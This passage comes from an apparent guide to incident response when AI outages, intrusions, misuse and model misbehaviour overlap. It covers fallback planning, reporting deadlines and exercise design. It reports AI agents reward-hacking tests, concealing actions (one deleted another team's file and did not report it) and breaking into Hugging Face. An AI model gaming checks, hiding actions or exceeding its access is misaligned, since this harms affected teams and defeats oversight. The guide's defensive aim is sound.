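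Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) says it was unclear which partners the failure at SpaceXAI's Memphis computing centre may have affected. Anthropic may be one of them, because it had agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. A common cause for the Claude and Grok failures is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. ITPro reports that Anthropic also relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft.

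Users leaving failed services could overload a fallback even if it shares no supplier with them. If three services are equally busy and two fail, the third could face triple its usual load. ITPro mentions speculation that people leaving Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT in this way, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, and the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence of an overload. A deployer that depends on a fallback should ask whether its contract reserves any capacity.

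### Tracing shared dependencies

A planner can find many of these connections with a fairly simple method:

1. Choose one function that the company can't afford to lose, such as refunds.
2. List everything a request passes through, once for the main model and once for the fallback.
3. Mark what the two routes share and what the suppliers haven't disclosed.
4. Do the same for the act of switching, including the portal, the login and the person who does it.
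5. Disconnect the main model and have staff complete a real task.

For the invented company whose only AI engineer is Marek, the result might look like this:

| Layer | Main route | Fallback route | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier A | Supplier B | No |
| Computing centre | A's own site and a rented one | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Network in front of the model | Cloudflare | Cloudflare | Yes |
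| Staff login | Company's single sign-on | Company's single sign-on | Yes |
| Prompts and customer records | One database | Same database | Yes |
| Person who can switch | Marek | Marek | Yes |

The company has two suppliers, but a failure in any one of four other parts could disable both routes. With little effort, the company could train a second person, keep a separate copy of the prompts and set up an emergency login. It may also be able to reach supplier B's model through another company's cloud, with a different network in front of it. Until supplier B answers the question about computing centres, the planner should assume that both suppliers share them.

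The last step reveals problems that a diagram doesn't show. Ticong suggests that employees should be able to finish the same task on the fallback without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers.

Maps like this go out of date quickly. ITPro reported Anthropic's deal with SpaceX in May 2026, so a map from April would have missed the connection that mattered in September. The planner could ask each supplier to give notice when it moves to a new computing centre, although a small customer may not get this notice.

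A second supplier is not always worth having. It means another contract, another set of keys for an intruder to steal and another company holding customers' data. A small deployer might do better with one supplier and a manual procedure that works.

### A fallback model can misbehave

Even an independent fallback may behave worse than the model it replaces. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent fools the check on its work or crosses a boundary instead of doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another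 team was using and didn't report it.

A fallback is often another company's model, an older version or a sibling from the same family. The published rates include an example of each:

| Main model | Cheating rate | Possible fallback | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash (another company) | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Claude Opus 5 (older version) | 14.1% |
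| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (same family) | 18.6% |

These estimates are rough (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the test can't reliably rank models with similar scores, though it clearly separates Astra from Flash. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

The best fallback also depends on the incident. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, so a company under such an attack might reasonably prefer one of them. Safeguards matter more in a misuse campaign. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

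Many real tasks give an agent no opportunity to cheat, but a test of cheating needs tasks that do. Multiplying 62.8% by the number of tasks a company runs each day would therefore overstate the amount of cheating. If 1 task in 50 offered the opportunity, and models behaved as they did in the test, Flash would cheat on about 1.3% of all tasks and Astra on about 0.02%.

Models also behave differently in different settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In large networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

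Vaid also found that cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Marking a cheat as rejected gave little protection, as most agents copied it anyway. A company that replaces a cheating model should therefore save a copy of the old model's work as evidence, then clear that work from any shared record before the fallback model reads it, because the fallback might otherwise start cheating too.

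Another test can produce a different ranking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran older models on hacking tasks, 475 times each. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor used to detect cheating may miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

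*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving in ordinary use, 217 of them about reward hacking. The reports don't give a rate because nobody knows how many tasks went well over the same period.

A deployer can learn more by trying the fallback on the deployer's own tasks, but a short trial gives only weak evidence. If the fallback doesn't cheat on any of 100 trial tasks, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3%, and it takes about 300 tasks without cheating to lower that upper bound to 1%. It therefore makes sense to give a fallback fewer permissions than the main model, for example by letting it draft refunds that a person must approve.

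### When responders depend on the AI that failed

The people fixing an outage may need the service that is down. The company incident.io, which sells incident response software, writes in the announcement for an October 2026 webinar (Sawhney and Tweed, 2026, *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*) that most engineering teams now use AI to write, review and run software but haven't treated it as a dependency, and that when it fails, the result is "internal incidents nobody has a runbook for". Responders can lose other tools too. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 disrupted email and chat as well as Copilot.

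Some companies may go further and put AI agents on call. Boris Tane, who founded a company on this idea, proposes that agents respond to every alert and page a person only for something new. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many problems this way. The danger is that an agent will try to fix an incident it can't. People would then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, possibly while it was still making changes. This is a prediction, not a recorded case, but it draws on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that no colleague would.

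A second incident would raise the stakes. An agent that is repairing an outage might restart the one server that investigators had kept as evidence. If the agent runs on the same provider as the company's product, it may also disappear just when two teams need it. These rules would limit the damage:

- People can stop every response agent with one switch that doesn't depend on the AI provider or the normal login.
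- An agent hands over to a person after its first failed repair, with a list of everything it changed.
- While another incident is open, an agent needs a person's approval for any step with a harmful entry in the conflict matrix.

The second rule loses some of the speed that makes agents attractive, since an agent might well have succeeded on its next attempt. A company could reasonably allow more attempts during a single routine fault.

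Responders also need a way to work without any of these systems. They should have a chat service or phone bridge with its own login, and a paper list of phone numbers that includes suppliers. Each responder should keep a dated copy of the playbooks on a laptop or in print. A few emergency accounts should work when the normal login is down. These accounts would be valuable to an intruder, so the company should lock their passwords away and set up an alert that goes off whenever someone uses one.

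Manual procedures work as a fallback only if staff still know them. A call centre that has used AI for two years may have few staff left who remember how to process a refund by hand. Handling a small share of cases manually every week would keep staff in practice, though it would be less efficient.

### Approving steps in advance

O'Brien and colleagues want labs to divide authority so that staff take fallback and containment steps when they are needed, and only then. They describe Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line trigger a pause. Such wide authority suits steps that are easy to reverse. Steps that cut off customers need a decision from someone more senior, with a deputy who can act at any hour.

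The checklist below is a starting point for a lab or large deployer. If another incident is open, anyone planning a step tells that incident's commander before taking it, and the Area Commander settles any disagreement. If a delay could get someone hurt or let an intruder steal a model, they act immediately and tell the commanders afterwards.

| Step | Who may take it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
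| Restrict users, rates or tools | Any on-call engineer | Which customers must keep access, and are their accounts secure? |
| Roll back the model | Incident commander | Is the stored copy intact, and which fixes does it lack? |
| Withdraw the model | Incident commander, or the head of safety alone | Do safety-critical customers have a working fallback? |
| Replace credentials | Head of security | Is the login service working, and do responders have emergency accounts? |
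| Isolate systems | Head of security | Can logs still get out, and does another team need this system? |
| Switch provider or model | Incident commander | What do the two routes share, and which protections would be lost? |
| Return to manual work | Head of the affected department | How many cases can staff handle, and which come first? |
| Restore service | Incident commander, with a second signature after a safety pause | Has someone saved the evidence, and can the system cope when users return? |

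## Reporting several incidents to regulators, customers and other companies

Containing an incident often creates a duty to report it. A lab that withdraws a model after a break-in might have to report to a European regulator, two American states and a data protection authority, each with its own deadline. The lab's customers may have to file reports as well.

### Which duties can run at once

These are the main rules as they stood in December 2026:

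| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Labs that have signed it | Their model led, or probably led, to serious harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The lab learns that its model was involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident involving the system | Usually 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The provider learns of the incident |
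| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | The developer has reason to believe it happened |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The company that decides how the data is used, often the deployer | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | The company learns of the breach |

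The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that a lab that hasn't signed must show its compliance another way. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

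*Article 73* of the EU AI Act imposes a separate reporting duty, which has little effect for now. It has applied since August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define those systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once they apply, a company that makes both the model and the system will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

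California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York then amended its own law to resemble it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The biggest remaining difference for incident teams is the reporting deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists it as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

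Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if the risk is of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A lab could therefore have its best model's weights stolen and not have to report it to either state, although the Code would require it to tell the AI Office within five days.

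Even in Europe, it isn't always clear whether an incident must be reported. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required a report that OpenAI made. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, so a lab that hasn't signed it can more easily argue that a break-in doesn't count.

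GDPR is the rule most likely to bind an ordinary deployer. If a lab holds personal data on a deployer's behalf, the lab must tell the deployer about a breach without undue delay. The deployer then has 72 hours to notify the regulator, normally counted from when it learns of the breach. A proposed EU law would extend this to 96 hours, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the proposal was still going through the legislative process.

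### A timeline with three incidents

Suppose a lab that has signed the Code finds in February 2027 that an intruder has copied customers' chat records. This is hour 0. At hour 20, staff confirm that the intruder has also been using stolen customer accounts to make the model attack other companies' servers. At hour 30, the lab withdraws the model, and a bank and a hospital lose the assistants they built on it.

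| Latest hour | Report | Due only if | Who drafts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | Lab's warning to police or another suitable authority | The misuse is a critical safety incident and puts lives in imminent danger | Commander of the misuse incident |
| 54 | Bank's first notice to its financial regulator | The bank classes the outage as major | The bank, using the lab's notice |
| 72 | Lab's data breach notice | The breach may put people at risk | Lawyer, with the compromise team |
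| 78 | Lab's first report to the AI Office on the outage | It seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Lawyer, with the outage team |
| 92 | Lab's report to New York | The misuse is a critical safety incident | Lawyer, with the misuse team |
| 140 | Lab's first report to the AI Office on the misuse | The attacks caused a serious cybersecurity breach | Lawyer, with the misuse team |
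| 380 | Lab's report to California | The misuse is a critical safety incident | Lawyer, reusing the New York report |

The bank's deadline comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which normally requires financial firms to report a major technology incident within four hours of classing it as major and within 24 hours of noticing it. Other deployers whose customers' records were stolen would have 72 hours to report the theft after the lab told them about it.

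In most versions of this scenario, the lab would owe only the reports at hours 72 and 140. The attacks would have to be extraordinarily harmful to trigger the state laws, and few outages are irreversible. It is also unclear whether withdrawing a model counts as the model's "involvement" in the disruption that follows. The lawyer should still put all seven deadlines on the calendar, because the facts may change. For example, the outage began last, but if it did irreversible damage at the hospital, the lab would have to report it more than two days before the misuse report was due.

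The deadline may also be earlier than hour 140. The Code covers incidents in which a lab suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause. If an engineer had good grounds at hour 8 to suspect that the model was attacking other companies, a cautious lab would count five days from then and file by hour 128.

The Code lets each lab choose who drafts its reports, but requires it to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. During concurrent incidents, it would be sensible for one lawyer to keep the calendar and draft the filings while each commander supplies and checks the facts. The warning at hour 44 is an exception, because a commander who thinks people may die shouldn't wait for a lawyer.

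This puts a lot of work on one person. In the worst case, the lab files five reports in 140 hours. The invented company from the roster has one lawyer, Ines, and one engineer, Marek. If each filing takes three hours of Marek's time, he has 15 fewer hours for repairs. A second person who can explain the technical facts would help, and so would forms completed in advance. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the AI Office's form, published in November 2025.

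### One report or several

The European Commission's code allows labs to put several similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period, but the first incident's deadline then applies to all of them. A lab could combine two misuse campaigns that used the same trick, but it should report a data breach and an outage separately because they have little in common.

No single report satisfies every regulator. The RAISE Act's duties apply in addition to those in any other law, although New York may later accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule. Draft European guidance would reduce some duplication for financial firms. Those that already report technology incidents under DORA would file a second report under Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*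 (2025).

The best approach is probably to keep one shared record of facts and write each filing from it. Every entry would have a time, a source and a level of confidence. Separate filings can then refer to each other, which also makes it easier to merge or split the incidents later.

### Stating a link that nobody has confirmed

If the lab leaves a suspected link between incidents out of its report, the regulator may treat one campaign as two minor events. If it states the link as fact, other companies may stop looking for a second intruder. Labs can avoid both problems under the Code, because they report to the best of their knowledge and record what they don't yet know. New York's standard is also "reasonable belief", not proof.

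At hour 72, the data breach notice could give the evidence and the time of the next update: "The stolen records included access keys. Someone used at least three of those keys in the attacks on other companies. We think the same intruder is responsible, but we have not ruled out a second one. We will update this by hour 96."

### Correcting an earlier report

Early reports on concurrent incidents will often be wrong. For example, OpenAI did not know at first that its own agent had broken into Hugging Face, so a first report could not have named the attacker.

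Companies can add to an incident report after filing it. New York lets developers file amended reports, and the GDPR lets companies supply information in stages. Under the Code, a lab's first report can omit the root cause. The lab then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Suppose the lab reports at hour 72 that the intruder copied 10,000 people's records, and finds at hour 100 that the number is 40,000. It should send the new number to everyone who received the old one, including deployers, who may have repeated it in their own filings. Each correction should state what changed and why, and the lab should keep the original report. If the lab keeps a list of who received each version, it won't have to search several people's email to find them.

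### Keeping customer notices consistent with filings

Customers need less detail than regulators, and some details would help an intruder. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, so a lab can tell the state about a weakness it hasn't fixed without the report becoming public through a records request. The public account must still be true. If the lab blames "routine maintenance" on its status page but reports an intruder to the state, it has misled its customers, and they may keep using stolen keys.

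A misleading incident notice may also break the law. The New York State Senate's bill forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Penalties for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most outage notices don't concern catastrophic risk, but the ban could cover a notice that played down a dangerous loss of control.

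One person should compare every notice with the shared record before it goes out. That person needs a deputy and shouldn't be able to delay an urgent warning over its wording.

### What deployers need to know

The Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no deadline for telling deployers that a model is going offline, so deployers have to get one into their contracts. In the example, if the notice reads only "service unavailable", the hospital might switch to an older model from the same lab and log in with a key that the intruder holds.

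A useful notice would answer these questions:

- Which models, versions and regions are unavailable, and are the lab's older models safe to use?
- Did the intruder obtain the deployer's keys or data, and should it replace the keys before switching?
- Would the same attack probably work on other companies' models?
- Does access through another company's cloud avoid the problem?
- From what time should the deployer recheck the model's work?
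- How long might the outage last, and when will the next update come?

Some answers will be guesses at hour 30, and the notice should label them as guesses. If it can, the lab should call the hospital before withdrawing the model, even if only an hour before, so that staff can prepare to work by hand. It should post the notice on a page customers already know, since criminals may send fake notices, as they did during the Microsoft 365 outage.

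### What rival labs can share

An intruder who loses access to one lab's model may move to another's. The second lab can respond much faster if it knows what to look for, such as the network addresses the intruder used, the pattern of stolen accounts, and the prompts that got past safeguards.

Some channels already exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative's playbook covers sharing with the US government. The Code also requires labs to make it easier for outsiders to report incidents to them or to the AI Office, and rival labs could report incidents this way too.

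Information travels more slowly through regulators. New York's new office may pass reports to other government bodies, but its first anonymised annual summary isn't due until January 2028. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

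Privacy and competition law limit what labs can exchange. Prompts may contain personal data, so a lab should remove names and unrelated conversation before sharing them. US antitrust agencies said in a 2014 policy statement that they do not expect properly designed sharing of cyber threat information to cause antitrust problems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection against lawsuits and antitrust claims. However, Congress let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025 and then extended it only briefly, so lawyers need to check that it is in force. Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computer systems, and it may not cover information about a model that misbehaves or a customer who asks a model about weapons.

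Prices, launch dates and spare capacity are much riskier subjects for competing labs to discuss. An agreement to withdraw their models together is also much riskier, even if the reason is safety. Labs can instead share the technical evidence and each make their own decision. If a withdrawal is likely to send a surge of customers to competitors, the lab can warn those competitors through a public announcement instead of a private conversation.

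### Early reports or fuller ones

The case for waiting to report is stronger with several incidents than with one. The people who know the facts are busy with repairs, early links between incidents are often false, and a mistaken report can lead other companies to investigate the wrong problem. Someone also has to answer the questions that follow a report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

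A report that arrives after the damage is done is useful only for learning lessons. If they are warned early, deployers can replace keys on suspicion alone, and a regulator that hears from three labs in one day may notice a campaign that no single lab could see. Customers can still sue, but reporting early carries less legal risk than many companies fear because, as act legal points out, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

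No study compares early and late reports of AI incidents, so when to report depends on what the recipient can do with the information. A lab should send a short warning at once if it would let someone prevent harm with little effort, for example by replacing a key. If the likely response is drastic, such as a hospital abandoning a system that works, the lab can wait for better evidence unless lives are at risk. It can almost always explain the cause later.

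Deadlines that start with a suspicion give staff an incentive not to write their suspicions down, because they appear to gain time that way. A lab could counter this by logging when anyone first raises a possible link between incidents, and by letting any responder ask the lawyer to start the countdown.

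## Designing an exercise with several failures

An exercise lets a company find out before a crisis whether staff would follow its ranking, check its fallbacks and meet its deadlines. Most AI exercises rehearse one failure at a time. The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) has separate one-hour scenarios about a misleading chatbot, a recruitment tool that may be unfair and a grant application with false citations. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) describes a 60-minute role-play about a single fictional system. Gekker and colleagues want exercises that test coordination between labs and deployers, and an exercise with several failures is a good way to do that.

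### Objectives, format and people

American emergency planners use a federal guide, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). They begin with a few objectives, each of which should be specific, measurable and time-bound. In the guide's example, a city's staff issue a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. For concurrent AI incidents, three objectives would be enough:

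- Within 20 minutes of the first sign of a second failure, someone opens a second incident and tells the first commander.
- Within 15 minutes of the first sign of a third, the lab names a coordinator, who ranks the incidents in writing.
- Before anyone switches to a fallback, someone checks what it shares with the failed system.

The objectives determine the format:

| Format | What people do | What it can test here |
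|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Discuss a scenario with a facilitator | Whether the plan has gaps, such as no agreed ranking |
| Functional | Respond in real time, but usually only simulate moving people and equipment | How quickly staff notice and coordinate incidents |
| Full-scale | Respond in real time with real people and equipment, often from several organisations | Whether a fallback can carry real traffic |

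In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator decides when to move on, so the times depend on the facilitator as much as on the team. The first two objectives therefore need a functional exercise. A company can still talk through the same scenario as a tabletop first, which would reveal the problems that are easiest to fix.

A four-hour exercise is a compromise between the time technical staff need and the time senior managers can spare. In *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training*, Parenthoën, Castillo and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from 28 exercises with French councils, hospitals, fire services and companies. Half a day was much too short for technical staff to learn their way around a simulated computer network and then defend it, but the organisers couldn't keep a group of senior managers together for longer. A four-hour exercise should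 therefore use printed logs and mock dashboards instead of a live network.

After choosing a scenario, planners turn it into a master scenario events list, which sets out every inject in order. Under HSEEP, each entry has a time, a sender, a recipient, the message, the expected response and the objective it serves. Controllers deliver the injects and play anyone who isn't taking part, such as a reporter. They also hold contingency injects, which they use only if players miss a step that the rest of the scenario depends on. Evaluators watch and take notes but don't intervene.

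### Choosing which failures to combine

Four kinds of failure can be combined into six pairs, four triples and one set of all four. Rehearsing each pair separately takes six exercises. A single exercise with all four failures includes every pair, but if the response breaks down, any of the six pairs could be the reason.

Three triples are a good middle option. Any three of the four possible triples cover all six pairs of failures, while two triples always miss one pair. One kind of failure appears in all three triples, so it should be the one the company most needs to rehearse. Infrastructure compromise is a strong candidate because it can make routine steps such as rollbacks and restarts harmful.

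| Pair | Exercise 1: compromise, misbehaviour, misuse | Exercise 2: compromise, misbehaviour, outage | Exercise 3: compromise, misuse, outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise and misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compromise and misuse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compromise and outage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misbehaviour and misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Misbehaviour and outage | No | Yes | No |
| Misuse and outage | No | No | Yes |

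No two rows are the same, so if just one pair gives the team trouble, and does so every time, the planners can identify it. For example, breakdowns in exercises 1 and 2 but not 3 would point to the pair of compromise and misbehaviour.

Real results will be harder to interpret. Two troublesome pairs, misbehaviour with misuse and misbehaviour with outage, would produce the same pattern, and the team should also be improving from one exercise to the next. The team could check the diagnosis with a shorter session that includes only the suspected pair.

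None of the six pairs combines two failures of the same kind. The invented company from the staffing estimates should add a session with two simultaneous misuse campaigns, because that is the overlap it is most likely to face.

### Why the order of onset matters

Three failures can begin in six orders, and each order gives the team a somewhat different problem. If the intrusion comes before the outage, security staff may be able to replace stolen keys while logins still work, but they will probably blame the intruder for the outage. If the outage comes first, the best engineers are already busy, and the alert about the intruder may go to a system that nobody can open. A team that copes with one order may fail with the other, so the most important triple is worth running at least twice, with a different failure first each time.

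### Finding plausible links with STPA

An exercise needs failures that interact in believable ways. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, is useful here because it covers more than component failures. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components that are all working.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

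1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback they receive.
3. List the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out how someone might come to take them.

Klein (2025), an engineer at Google, applies the method to software outages. The on-call engineer is the controller, and the control action is rolling back to the previous version. The feedback is response errors, the release timeline and customer complaints.

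Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a control action can be hazardous. Applied to a rollback during concurrent AI incidents, they could produce these links:

| Type of hazardous action | Example with a second failure |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is not given | Engineers don't roll back a misbehaving model because they blame an outage for its mistakes |
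| An unsafe action is given | They load an earlier version from a store that an intruder can alter |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | They roll back before saving the agents' sessions, so nobody can trace what the agents changed |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | They return to the faulty version as soon as the outage ends |

In the fourth step, the planner works out why a competent engineer would make each mistake. Often the engineer lacks feedback. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels hospital appointments. Every request succeeds, so the response error count stays normal and only complaints reveal the fault. If an outage is producing hundreds of complaints at the same time, the engineer may never see the few about cancellations. The planner can use this plausible link between the two failures to decide which injects to write.

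There is some evidence that STPA produces usable scenarios for AI systems. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame about a swarm of surveillance drones that AI agents help to run. The defending team used a security version of STPA to anticipate attacks, and the attacking team used a modified form to design them. The attackers devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the defenders' system and 10 at least partly succeeded. One successful attack used ambiguous signals to draw a drone away from the real threat. The list also included flooding the human operator with alerts from several drones at once.

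The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, even though they knew the system better than the attackers did. One team's analysis is therefore not enough, and planners could ask a second group to do its own analysis and then compare the two lists. Every team in the wargame used STPA, so the results don't show that it works better than ordinary brainstorming.

In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) have workshop participants draw the control structure of incident response itself. This is a good first task for the planners of an AI exercise, since many of the hazards they want to test come from responders' actions.

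### A four-hour script

The script below is for exercise 2, which involves a lab and a hospital that uses the lab's model to manage appointments. Eight people play for the lab and three for the hospital, in separate rooms. Each room has a controller and an evaluator. A third controller runs the events list, and a fourth plays the cloud supplier, other customers and the press.

The controllers know three facts that the players have to discover:

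- The model version released yesterday treats some follow-up appointments as duplicates and cancels them.
- An intruder is using a contractor's stolen key to copy customers' records. The same key opens the store of earlier model versions, though the intruder hasn't altered them.
- A network fault at a cloud supplier has disrupted the lab's staff logins and part of its service. The hospital's fallback, another company's model, runs in the same cloud region.

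The three failures have unrelated causes. The first 20 minutes are for a briefing, and play ends at 3:15, which leaves 45 minutes for discussion.

| Time | Inject | Recipient | Forced decision | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | A clerk finds that the AI has cancelled 14 follow-up appointments | Hospital's duty manager | Let the AI go on cancelling, or stop it? | The hospital treats this as its own bug and doesn't call the lab |
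| 0:35 | Two other customers report wrong cancellations, both on yesterday's version | Lab's support lead | Declare an incident and roll back? | A rollback looks quick and harmless |
| 0:55 | A contractor's key has opened the store of customer records and earlier models | Lab's head of security | Open a second incident, and tell whom? | The first commander doesn't see the alert and may be loading a model from that store |
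| 1:10 | Staff logins fail and a third of customers' requests time out | Lab's operations engineer | Restart the servers? Who coordinates all three incidents? | One of the servers may hold traces of the intruder |
| 1:20 | False link: a respected colleague, played by a controller, writes that logins failed four minutes after the intruder's last action, so this is one attack | All lab players | Merge the incidents? | The timing is right, and nobody has asked the cloud supplier |
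| 1:40 | The lead AI engineer is taken ill and leaves the room | Lab's incident commanders | Who checks the earlier model? | Two incidents depend on the same engineer, and the deputy can't open the store |
| 2:00 | The hospital has 300 requests waiting and its fallback is timing out | Hospital's duty manager | Wait, use the lab's earlier model or work by hand? | The earlier model is the fastest choice, but nobody may have checked it |
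| 2:20 | The intruder has copied the hospital's records | Lab's lawyer | Whom to tell, and by when? | The people who know the facts are busy |
| 2:40 | The head of sales wants logins fixed first; security wants every key replaced now | Lab's coordinator | Which incident comes first, and should the keys wait? | Replacing keys while logins are down could lock responders out |
| 3:00 | The cloud supplier repairs its network and customers return | Both rooms | What to restore, and in what order? | Players declare all three incidents over |

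The injects arrive about 18 minutes apart on average, and few go to everyone. The hospital learns about the cancellations first, and the head of security learns about the intruder, so the players have to talk to each other to see the whole situation.

The false link is fair because players can disprove it. If someone asks the cloud supplier for its status, a controller reports a network fault that has also affected unrelated companies. Players who don't ask shouldn't get a hint, since the inject tests whether they check.

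The planners should choose the absent person from the roster. In the invented company, that would be Marek. The absent engineer can sit with an evaluator and write down every question that colleagues can't answer. These questions become a list of things to document.

Contingency injects keep the exercise moving when the team stalls. For example, if the lab still has no coordinator at 1:30, a controller playing a board member phones to ask who is in charge. Evaluators record that the team needed prompting, and the exercise can continue to the ranking decision at 2:40.

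### What to measure

Under HSEEP, planners set the measures while they are designing the exercise, not afterwards. Each measure here has a weakness that evaluators should watch for:

| Measure | How to count it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a second incident | From the alert at 0:55 until someone opens a second incident | Players expect another failure because they know this is an exercise |
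| Time to appoint a coordinator | From the login failure at 1:10 until every commander knows the name | The team may name someone who then does nothing |
| Conflicting orders issued | Pairs of instructions that staff can't both follow, or where one undoes the other | Evaluators may disagree about what conflicts |
| Deadlines missed | Share of the deadlines that applied | The team may report on time but get the facts wrong |
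| Unsafe fallbacks chosen | Switches to an unchecked model, or to manual work with no way of finding urgent cases | A team that never switches gets a perfect score |

To help correct for the last weakness, a sixth measure counts the patients who lose appointments before someone stops the cancellations. Controllers could add ten cancellations for every 15 minutes of inaction.

Most reporting deadlines are longer than the exercise, so the planners need shorter ones. For example, the exercise contract could require the lab to tell the hospital about stolen data within 30 minutes of confirming the theft. The planners could also require the lawyer to hand in a correct list of regulators' deadlines by 3:10.

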